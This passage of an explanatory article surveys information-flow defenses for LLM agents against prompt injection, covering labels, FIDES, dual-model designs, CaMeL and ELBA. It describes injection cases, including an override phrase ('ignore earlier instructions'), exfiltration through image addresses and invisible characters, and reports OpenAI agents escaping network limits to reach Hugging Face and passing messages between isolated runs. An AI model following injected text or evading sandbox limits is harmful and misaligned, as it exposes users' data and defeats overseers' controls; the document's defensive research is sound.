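# Controlling which tool outputs reach a language model: information-flow designs and the limits of a domain-only rule

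## What does it mean to control what reaches a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, so the model can request a web search, a file read or a simulation and receive the results. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, and in an ordinary agent this includes every tool result. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s, offers a way to keep some results out of the context. It tags each piece of data with where the data came from or who may see it, and checks the tags before the data moves on. Researchers have begun to build agents that use this method, mostly to stop attackers from taking over an agent through a web page or an email. The same method might also restrict a specialist system to information relevant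 to its field.

### The agent loop

Suppose an assistant for catalyst chemistry has three tools: a literature search, a simulator that estimates how a reaction will run, and a list of what the laboratory has in stock. A chemist asks it to find a nickel catalyst that could replace palladium in a reaction, and to check whether the laboratory has the ingredients.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such an assistant follows. The surrounding program sends the model a message from the developer, the chemist's request and a description of each tool with its parameters. The model replies with either text for the chemist or a tool call in a format the program can parse. If the model requests a literature search, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model.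 The model may then request a simulation, and after that a look at the stock list, and the program adds each result to the history. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer.

The program, not the model, runs the tools and can block a call, so it is the natural place for controls. It also keeps the history as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), and flattens that list into a single string every time it queries the model. A paper that the search returned in the first round is therefore still in the model's input in the tenth, when the model chooses what to do with the stock list.

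### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, from a stranger, tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger steals an email without breaking into anything. Costa and colleagues use this case to illustrate prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only have read. In a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, said the problem was still unsolved. He worried that an injection, which once produced only a bad answer, can set off a chain of real actions when a model has tools.

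The same failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a small model as a simulated email client and told it to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a friendly message about a team-building event asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the model issued the call to send one.

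Older software had this problem too, and developers have largely solved it there. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by setting the query's structure before adding the user's text, so the database cannot treat that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this defense does not carry over to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

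Developers mark the boundaries between messages with tags that give each message's role, but these tags are weak. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four models to recognise which tag surrounds a text. They trained the classifiers on identical text inside every tag, so that only the tag differed, and then ran them on real conversations. Text in the style of a user scored 76 to 88% as user text even inside tool tags. The score also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, those with the lowest scores succeeded 2% of the time and those with the highest 70%. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether the largest models behave the same way is an open question.

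Zverev and colleagues had earlier measured directly how well models separate instructions from data. They placed a small unrelated request, such as a question about the word for a group of crows, once among the model's instructions and once inside its data. Of the requests a model carried out when they were instructions, the score is the share it ignored when they were data. With no special prompting, nine models scored between 13% and 73%. Better prompts raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%. Fine-tuning brought the smaller models to about the same level, but they then carried out fewer of the requests placed among their instructions (50% on average, down from 68%). The scores are now out of date, since all nine models are old and none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data.

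A model can be built to process instructions and data differently, so the single undifferentiated stream is a design convention. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of data to distinguish it from instructions, and reports better separation scores even without safety training. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trains models of 4 and 7 billion parameters to handle system text, user text and their own output in parallel streams, and these models resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. Neither result is a guarantee, because a model that usually keeps data apart from instructions can still fail against a persistent attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences inside the model, so it treats the model as an untrusted component and puts enforcement in the system around it.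 The conjecture is unproven, though the record of attacks so far gives it some support.

### Labels and lattices

To enforce a rule on data, a program needs a record of what kind of data it is handling. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning proposed giving every file, variable and user a security class, which work on agents now calls a label. In her model, the flow relation A → B means that information in class A may move into class B, and the operator ⊕ gives the class of anything a program computes from two inputs. A value computed from a and b may enter c only if class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c).

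Denning showed that under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a join, the lowest class that is at or above both. She argued that, for consistency, a program allowed to store a + b in c must also be allowed to store a alone in c, because it could do so by setting b to zero. The label on a combination must therefore be at least as restrictive as the label on each of its inputs.

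Costa and colleagues use two small lattices, one for trust, with the levels trusted and untrusted, and one for secrecy, with the levels public and secret. Data may flow upwards, from trusted to untrusted and from public to secret, but not back. "Trusted" sits below "untrusted" because data with a higher label may go to fewer places. Text that combines data from both levels of a lattice takes the higher label, called the join, so a text made from trusted and untrusted parts is untrusted, and a text made from public and secret parts is secret.

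In the laboratory, the stock list is trusted and secret, while a paper from the open web is untrusted and public. A recommendation that draws on both is untrusted and secret, the most restrictive label. Carrying labels forward from inputs to everything computed from them is called taint tracking. Labels can also be more specific than secret or public. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a text that combines them.

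### Where the program checks

Labels take effect only when a program compares them with a rule at a sink, a place where data arrives, such as an outgoing email. Costa and colleagues describe two checks for the email. The first allows a consequential call, such as sending the email, only if the decision to make the call and all of its arguments are trusted. The second allows information to leave through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel has permission to read the information.

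In the email case, the stranger's message has made the whole context untrusted, so the program blocks the theft however the model interprets the request. It also blocks the legitimate summary to the manager, because the model wrote it after reading the same message. Designs that hide the message from the model that chooses the actions can make such tasks possible again.

A check does little if data can bypass it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but they could still make outside requests through a shared service for downloading software packages. They also used that service to pass messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

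The model's context can be a sink too. Costa and colleagues check only before tool calls, because they count a query to the model as harmless in itself. They note that where this assumption fails, the program could check every action that the planner proposes, including queries to the model. (The planner is the model, with its surrounding program, that decides which tools to call.)

### Flows that nobody copies

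A program can reveal data without copying it. Denning distinguished explicit flow, in which a program moves data or something computed from it, from implicit flow, in which the program's choice of action reveals something about the data. Her example is one line of code: if a = 0 then b := c. When a is zero, the program copies c into b, which is an explicit flow. Someone who later looks at b also learns something about a, which is an implicit flow. This is true even if the program never copied c, since an unchanged b suggests that a was not zero.

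The chemistry assistant would create an explicit flow if it pasted the laboratory's palladium stock figure into a query to an outside literature database. It would create an implicit flow if it searched for palladium substitutes only when stock ran low, because the database's operator could then guess that stock was low even though the query contained no inventory data.

A system that rules out both kinds has noninterference: what an observer sees does not depend at all on the protected data. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea for groups of users. Take any sequence of commands w, delete every command that came from group G, and call the remainder w − G. Group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

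output to u after w = output to u after w − G.

If a file does not exist at the start and the members of G can create and delete it, u must always find it missing, whatever they have done. In the laboratory's case, the database operator would have to see the same queries whatever the stock list contained.

Few agents could work under full noninterference. Costa and colleagues point out that it would in effect forbid calls to tools with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read a secret. The assistant could not search the literature after looking at the stock list, for example. They settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that prevents direct copying but not implicit flows. TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, was designed with the same compromise. Even full noninterference does not cover the inference of forbidden facts from permitted ones, as Goguen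 and Meseguer state at the outset.

### Deliberate exceptions

Declassification is the deliberate release of protected data. A laboratory that keeps its stock list secret still has to order supplies, so its program may tell a supplier that the laboratory needs five grams of palladium. Endorsement marks data as more trusted for a particular purpose. For example, the program might accept a temperature from an untrusted paper as a simulator setting after checking that the value is a number within a sensible range.

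Exceptions can weaken a strict system without anyone noticing. Goguen and Meseguer objected to the custom of exempting whole "trusted processes" from the rules, and wanted precise policies for what each part of a system may do. One way to keep an exception small is to limit how much information it lets through. Costa and colleagues note that a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy may allow it while blocking a free-form sentence. A signature is a weaker reason for an exception than it looks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication establishes where a document came from, not whether its content is safe.

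### Two rules for one paper

Most of this work on agents aims to enforce the injection rule, under which untrusted text must not steer actions. Costa and colleagues state it informally: a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. The domain rule instead allows only information relevant to a system's field to enter its context. An operator might want this rule in order to withhold information about other subjects from a specialist system.

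Suppose the chemistry assistant's search returns a paper on nickel catalysts. The paper gives a preparation method, a reaction temperature and the yields. It also names the authors' employer, the location of a plant and the supplier of the nickel salt. The domain rule would let the chemistry reach the model and keep out the rest.

| Text | Trust | Secrecy | Under the domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
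| The chemist's request | trusted | public | admit |
| The laboratory's stock list | trusted | secret | admit |
| The paper's preparation method and yields | untrusted | public | admit |
| The paper's employer, plant location and supplier | untrusted | public | keep out |

The preparation method and the plant location carry identical labels for trust and secrecy because they come from the same public paper, so the domain rule needs its own labels. Denning described a system with medical, financial and criminal records in which information may enter only those places that have clearance for its subjects. Labeling by subject is harder than labeling by source, which is enough for the injection rule. A program can mark everything from the open web as untrusted without reading it, but the subject of a fact can depend on who is using it. One chemist may treat the name of a nickel supplier as an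 irrelevant commercial detail, while another uses it as a clue about impurities.

A system can follow one of these rules and still break the other. A preparation method with a command hidden among its steps could pass a careless check for chemistry and still hijack the assistant. The plant's location does not steer the assistant, but it breaks the domain rule as soon as the model reads it. The injection rule lets the model read a stranger's text if the program then withholds consequential actions, so the program can still catch a problem at the tool call. The domain rule forbids the reading itself, so the program has to check text before it enters the context. If that check wrongly admits a text, the model reads it before any later check can act.

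## How can a planner use data it never reads?

A planner can arrange work on a document without having the document in its context. Ordinary code holds the document and gives the planner a name for it, which the planner passes to whichever tool should receive the text. This becomes difficult when the planner needs to know something about the contents to choose its next step. Researchers developed the designs below to prevent prompt injection, but the designs are also relevant to the domain rule because they control what a model reads, not only what it does afterwards.

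### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed a design for an assistant meant to work through his email safely. A privileged model takes instructions from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, calls both models and keeps data in variables. Willison doubted that asking the user to approve each action would help, since people soon learn to click "OK" on everything. He also doubted that AI could reliably detect attacks, because nobody can predict the form of every attack.

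Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then an instruction to summarize $VAR1. The controller fetches the email, inserts its text into the quarantined model's prompt, and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then writes a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it displays the reply. The privileged model's context never contains the email or the summary.

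The controller has to hide the summary as carefully as the email, because an instruction in the email can make the quarantined model repeat it in the summary. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then pass on the answer after checking that it is exactly one of those categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complex and the assistant less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also relies on the user's messages being safe, which they aren't if someone tricks the user into pasting in an attacker's text. Attackers can also target the user through the quarantined model's output, which the controller displays. A manipulated summary could persuade the user to copy private data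 into a website, or include an image whose web address sends the data to the attacker. Willison therefore wanted assistants to show only links and images from approved addresses. Another flaw is that an attacker can redirect an email by changing an address inside a variable. In 2025 Willison wrote that CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this flaw.

### What FIDES hides and what it shows

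FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines variables with labels. They first describe a simpler planner that puts every tool result into a variable, so it hides a harmless date as well as a stranger's message. FIDES hides data only if showing it would raise the label of the context.

Suppose the catalyst chemist's assistant runs a literature search and gets back one record with four fields. The database assigned the record number and the date, so the search tool labels them trusted. The paper's authors wrote the title and the abstract, so the tool labels those untrusted. The context so far contains only the developer's message and the chemist's request, which makes it trusted and public. FIDES then handles the record in three steps:

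1. It checks any label on the record as a whole. If that label is not at or below the context's label, FIDES stores the entire record under a new variable name.
2. Otherwise it opens the record and makes the same comparison for each field, and for anything nested inside a field.
3. It leaves a field that passes as it is. It moves a field that fails into the planner's memory, together with the field's label, and puts a variable name in its place.

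The model receives the record number and the date, but a placeholder such as #search_papers-result-0.title# replaces the title. The placeholder's name identifies the tool, the result and the field, so the model can infer what kind of data it is handling. No data with a more restrictive label than the context's has entered the context, so the context's label stays at trusted and public, and the search does not restrict what the assistant can do next.

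The model can use these names as arguments in a tool call. Just before the tool runs, the program replaces each name with the stored value and its label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels, so policies can be more precise. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that requires the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted but allows an untrusted message body. The assistant could then send the abstract to a colleague without the planner reading it.

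A planner can still count values that are hidden from it. Costa and colleagues document a run in which a user asked an agent to find the channel with the fewest messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, and add Alice to it. FIDES's simpler relative, which cannot look inside variables, did this by requesting the messages from each channel, receiving lists of variable names, and choosing the channel that returned an empty list. The planner read none of the messages, but anyone who could post in those channels could have changed its choice by changing the counts.

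Under the domain rule, the program would have to compare new data with a fixed limit, whereas FIDES compares it with the context's current label. Once untrusted text has entered the context, FIDES therefore shows further untrusted text in full. This does little harm under the injection rule, because the program already refuses consequential calls from such a context. Under the domain rule, however, once one irrelevant fact had entered the context, the program would show the planner all the others. The published tests also do not show how well hiding works for purposes other than trust, because Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on checks before tool calls to stop secrets from leaking.

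### Questions with a limited answer

Variables are enough until the planner must make a choice that depends on hidden data. FIDES offers two tools for that case. The inspect tool copies a variable's contents into the context and raises the context's label accordingly. The query_llm tool sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can pass that answer to another tool unread, or use inspect to read it.

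The planner specifies the type of answer it wants, and the program can enforce that type through constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding rules out every token that would break the required format. A manipulated model can still answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, but it cannot add a sentence of instructions.

Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information a value can carry:

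Boolean ⊑ enumeration ⊑ string.

A Boolean is either true or false, so it carries at most one bit. An enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, and a list of eight options carries at most three bits. A string is free text with no fixed limit. FIDES adds the type to the label, which becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ gives the trust and secrecy and μ gives the type. When the program combines two values, it joins the two parts separately:

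(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

A yes-or-no answer from a public web page has the label ((untrusted, public), Boolean). A policy can use the type to apply the exception for one-bit answers. Two Booleans combine into another Boolean, so the label does not record how many answers were combined, and many small answers can add up to a large disclosure.

This makes the exception more useful against injection than against irrelevant information. The chemistry planner might check whether a paper reports a yield above 80% and run a simulation only if it does. It might also check whether the authors' plant is in Belgium. Neither answer could contain a command, but the answer about Belgium would give the planner a fact that the domain rule is meant to keep out. The answer's type limits how much information the planner receives, but not its subject. The quarantined model still reads the whole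 paper, so an operator who wants the domain rule to cover every model would need another filter in front of the quarantined one.

### Plans that depend on the data

How much a planner needs to read depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data turns out to be. Let D be the set of possible starting states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

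⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

At least one sequence must appear in every S(d). Otherwise, the task is data-dependent, and the planner needs some information about the data to succeed.

Forwarding the latest three emails to someone on Slack is data-independent. The planner calls read_emails, receives a variable, and passes it to send_message. Sending a summary of those emails is also data-independent, even though a model has to read them. The planner calls query_llm to have a quarantined model write the summary, then passes the result to send_message without reading it. Instructions in an email could still tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, but they could not change who receives the message or add another tool call.

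Now suppose the user asks the assistant to read the top three emails, check whether any of them requests a meeting, and create a calendar event if so. No fixed plan will do, because the assistant should create an event in some cases and stop in others. FIDES solves the task with five calls:

| Call | What the program does | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. read_emails | Fetches three emails and stores them as #read_emails_0 | That the emails are available |
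| 2. query_llm, Boolean answer | Asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and stores the answer as #query_llm_0 | That an answer is available |
| 3. inspect | Copies #query_llm_0 into the context | Yes or no |
| 4. query_llm, event details | Has the quarantined model extract the details of the event in the format the calendar needs and stores them as #query_llm_1 | That the details are available |
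| 5. set_event | Replaces #query_llm_1 with the details and creates the event | That the call has run |

If the answer at the third call is no, the planner stops. If one of the emails proposes Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie, the event will contain that time and those names, even though the planner has not read them.

Strictly, the plan breaks the rule that a tool call must come only from trusted inputs, because after the third call the context contains a value derived from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues would make the exception for Booleans here, which leaves an attacker with some influence. A stranger's email can cause the assistant to create an event and can supply its details, because the policy does not require the arguments to be trusted. Requiring trusted arguments would block this attack, but it would also block every genuine meeting request from outside.

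An enumeration lets the planner choose among more courses of action. For example, the quarantined model could choose whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email, and the planner could then carry out that choice. This works only if the developer or the planner can list the options in advance. They can't do that for a request to complete everything due today on a to-do list, because the to-do items are themselves the instructions. The planner has to read those items in full, and if they are untrusted, the program will block consequential calls afterwards.

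The share of data-dependent tasks varies greatly by type of work. Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack work. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 43% in both banking and Slack. The other 90% of travel tasks followed a fixed plan but needed a quarantined model to read something. A literature assistant would probably have many data-dependent tasks, since a chemist's next search often depends on the results in the last paper.

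A planner that sees only part of a record sometimes guesses the rest instead of asking about it. In one banking task, a user asked for the price of a New Year's gift. The transaction descriptions were hidden, but only one payment was dated 1 January, and the simpler planner reported its amount. In another task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password without inspecting the hidden description. This broke no policy because the context had remained trusted. The labels do not show whether a planner's conclusion was a guess.

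Costa and colleagues benchmarked a version of FIDES without constrained decoding, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks. Their benchmark therefore did not test the guarantee that a Boolean query returns only a Boolean. In the tests, GPT-4o, the main model they used, sometimes confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have. A stronger reasoning model, o1, handled variables better, though both models are now old.

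### FIDES outside the laboratory

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an assistant that reads public bug reports, one of which contains a hidden request to publish a file of passwords. By default, FIDES replaces each untrusted tool result with a variable, and a quarantined model with no tools processes the contents in a single turn. If developers turn this hiding off, the main model reads the malicious report, and FIDES relies on its checks before tool calls to prevent the theft. Microsoft considers these checks sufficient where the only concern is that untrusted data might steer sensitive tools, but they would not enforce the domain rule.

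Hiding requires an additional model call and leaves the agent working from summaries, but the main model doesn't have to process long documents. The protection also depends on a default setting that Microsoft's two accounts describe differently. In the May announcement, output from a tool that the developer forgot to label is trusted by default, so the main model would see it in full. In Microsoft's developer documentation, the default is untrusted, so the program would hide the output.

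Other researchers have changed how much the planner may see. *MAS-Guard* (2026) compares its own safeguards with a stricter adaptation of FIDES, in which the planner can read only Booleans and choices from a limited list. Everything larger, including text from other agents, stays behind a reference until the program passes it to a tool or delivers the final answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) instead gives its planner, Prudentia, more information about the controls. Prudentia sees the labels and the tool policies, as *APPA* (2026) explains, and can choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person for approval. Costa and colleagues had suggested a similar approach after FIDES failed to return a password-reset link from an inbox because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

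### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole design, called type-directed privilege separation, on limited answers. A quarantined agent reads untrusted content and may send the privileged agent only four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It may send several values together if each has a permitted type. Free text can go into a variable that the privileged agent cannot open. The privileged agent may send any information to the quarantined agent, because the quarantined agent cannot choose actions.

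Jacob and colleagues argue that the plain dual-model pattern is too restrictive for any application that bases its decisions on untrusted content. The privileged model cannot read the variables that the quarantined model fills, so it cannot act on what they contain. They built three agents that face this problem.

The first is a shopping agent that judges a product partly by its reviews, any of which might contain an injection. The quarantined agent reads each review and returns two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. A single hostile review can barely move a median, so the design works as long as attackers have not written most of the reviews.

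A calendar agent negotiates meeting times by email. The quarantined agent reads the other person's messages and returns the proposed time slots, each from a fixed set. It puts the topic and any video link into a variable, which the program later inserts into the calendar event. Only the privileged agent can see the user's calendar, and it never sees the emails, so a malicious correspondent has no way to instruct it.

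For the third application, fixing software bugs, the quarantined agent reads the bug report and searches a read-only copy of the code. It returns the file's number in a sorted list and the line numbers of the bug. A file name would be text, so ordinary code looks up the name from the number. The privileged agent then writes a repair without reading the report. It is given only the bug's location and has to work out what is wrong. The share of bugs fixed fell from 49.7% to 14.6%, while the shopping and calendar agents performed no worse than before.

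The claim that the dual-model pattern could not support these applications holds only for its strict form. Willison's exception for fixed categories would already let the calendar agent's time slots through, and FIDES can reveal a Boolean or a choice from a list in the same way. Jacob and colleagues extend the exception to numbers and show how to design an application around it. They assume the developer knows the application well enough to choose the fields beforehand. They concede that this can be hard to do without making the application less useful, and that correct types do not make the values true. A share-trading agent that reads social media could be perfectly protected against injected commands and still lose money because of many false posts.

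Jacob and colleagues judge a type by whether its values could express an instruction, while Costa and colleagues judge it by how much information its values could carry. The two tests give different results for integers. Nobody would read a single integer as a command, but an integer of unlimited length can encode an entire paragraph. An operator who wants to keep information out of a system, and not only commands, would have to limit the range of each number as well as its type.

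With such limits, a list of fields can serve as a crude domain filter. The chemist's developer might allow a metal from a fixed list, a temperature between −100 and 500 °C and a yield between 0 and 100%. The list has no field for the plant's location or the supplier, so a quarantined model that fills in the fields as intended can't pass those details on. It also can't report an unexpected side reaction, which may be the most useful information in the paper.

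### Where these designs fit

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In the strictest design, the model chooses from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. In another, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data. The six also include the dual-model pattern and an extension in which the model writes a complete program in advance, as CaMeL does.

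The remaining two are map-reduce and context minimisation. In map-reduce, a separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer for another step to combine. To collect a month's invoices, for example, one model per file would answer only whether the file is an invoice. In context minimisation, the program deletes text that the model no longer needs. A sales chatbot would turn a customer's message into a database query and then drop the message, so that a demand for a discount hidden in it could not affect the reply.

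FIDES is a version of the dual-model pattern that does not commit to a plan in advance. *SPA* (2026) describes it as alternating between planning and tool use, with the context's combined label determining which tool calls are still allowed. Jacob and colleagues place their own design between the dual-model pattern and map-reduce. The shopping agent has elements of both, since the quarantined agent scores each review separately and the privileged agent acts on the combined scores.

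None of this protects the content that passes through a variable. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot change the plan, but it can rewrite the body of the email. If the quarantined model also has access to private data, it can hide that data in a draft reply using invisible characters.

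Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that developers can secure general-purpose agents with current models, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model reads a software library's documentation and converts it into a formal description of the library's functions, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. This format is more restrictive than free text but less restrictive than numbers. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion and reach the main model if the format is strict enough. However, the main model loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally use to learn how the library works.

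## What do capabilities add to a split between two models?

Hiding data from the planner protects the plan, but the values that fill in the plan can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Under the dual-model pattern, the planner writes the correct steps without reading the notes: find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then carries out the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

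Debenedetti and colleagues described this flaw in Willison's pattern when they published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him.

Limiting the type of the answer does not help here, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. The program needs a record of where the address came from and who may read the document. CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") stores both in tags called capabilities, which it attaches to each value.

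### A plan written as a program

CaMeL's planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. For Bob's document, a simplified program could look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", notes, type=Email)
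document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes in a restricted version of Python, which CaMeL's designers chose because language models already write Python well. A custom interpreter parses the program into a tree and runs it piece by piece, so it can apply extra rules to every operation. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the planner can't define functions or use recursion. Even with these restrictions, some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names exceptions and values whose types can change as the program runs, and recommends a language designed for security instead.

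Writing the program first fixes which sequences of tool calls are possible. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Data from tools can determine which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one. Suppose the program emails a document if the request is marked urgent in the notes, and otherwise posts it in a chat channel. Someone who edits the notes can choose between the email and the post, but can't add a bank transfer.

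Willison also sees a privacy benefit. The planner has to be a capable model, so it usually runs on another company's servers, but that company never sees what the tools return. Extracting an address from some notes is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it.

### Bob's document, call by call

A capability in CaMeL has two parts, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain: the sources of a value and the people who may read it. The interpreter also keeps a graph of which values the program computed from which others. Suppose everyone who attended the meeting can edit the notes, and only the user and Bob may read the document. The tags would then be as follows:

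| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Meeting notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| title | Meeting notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| address | Meeting notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| document | The user's files, and the notes that supplied its title | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The policy allows the first four lines of the program because they only read data. The interpreter then reaches send_email with the attacker's address as the recipient.

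Willison's example policy allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. The address came from notes that other people can edit, so the program refuses the call unless the user already trusts the address. It can also stop and ask the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a policy that checks whether the recipient is permitted to read everything the email contains. The attacker is not permitted to read the document, so this policy also makes the program refuse the call.

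A policy based only on sources would block an honest request too, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes as the false one. The policy based on readers allows the real address because Bob may read the document, but it doesn't check that the document is the right one. If an attacker makes the quarantined model return the title of another document that Bob may read, the call still goes through.

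Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison says he struggles to think through access rules after two decades in application security, and that expecting ordinary users to do it makes him nervous. Asking the user about doubtful tool calls brings back the problem of people who approve everything.

CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. No single call breaks that rule, so checking calls individually can't enforce it. Another rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, possibly after a long and expensive analysis.

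CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by examining the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner for repair. It assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It leaves some checks to CaMeL because they depend on values that aren't known in advance, such as the address in Bob's case, which the quarantined model must first extract.

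### Tags for the branch taken

In its normal mode, CaMeL treats a value as depending only on the values the program used to compute it. This misses implicit flows, such as when the chemistry assistant searches for palladium substitutes only if stock runs low. The planner wrote the search phrase itself, so CaMeL labels the phrase trusted and public.

CaMeL's strict mode covers this case by treating any value that the program assigns inside a conditional block or a loop as also dependent on the condition that controls the block. The search phrase therefore takes on the restrictions of the stock list, and a policy that keeps the stock list secret blocks the search. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give the example of an injected instruction to email the word "rich!" to an attacker if a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. The email doesn't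 contain the balance, but CaMeL blocks it because the program read the balance to decide whether to send it.

When Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, whose own design comes next, ran CaMeL with and without strict mode on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, all the results were within 4% of each other, although one would expect strict mode to block more legitimate work. There are only 21 of these tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Strict mode also doesn't guarantee that CaMeL catches every implicit flow. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss a flow through a branch that the program skips, and they note that nobody has proved its tracking sound.

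### A subagent that keeps its tools

Garby and colleagues argue that CaMeL and FIDES are unnecessarily rigid because they build the split between two models into their architecture. If a program can start a separate conversation with a model and label the output, then isolation is one of the policies the program can express.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents a system of this kind, called ELBA. The model writes its actions as Haskell programs, and the developer writes the surrounding software in Haskell too. Haskell's type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if, for example, it uses text where a function needs a number. Haskell's types also restrict a program's effects on the outside world, such as writing a file or contacting a website.

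Zhou and colleagues first show how types alone can enforce a rule about sources. Suppose a developer wants every entry in a bibliography to come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer defines a type for trusted entries that only the function that fetches DBLP records can produce. The function that adds entries to the bibliography accepts only that type. The model can write any code to sort or filter the entries, but the type checker rejects a program that writes an invented entry straight into the file. In a test with 100 topics, ELBA produced 925 citations, none with a false author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search produced 19 false citations among 1,002.

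When a program asks an agent for something, ELBA goes through three steps:

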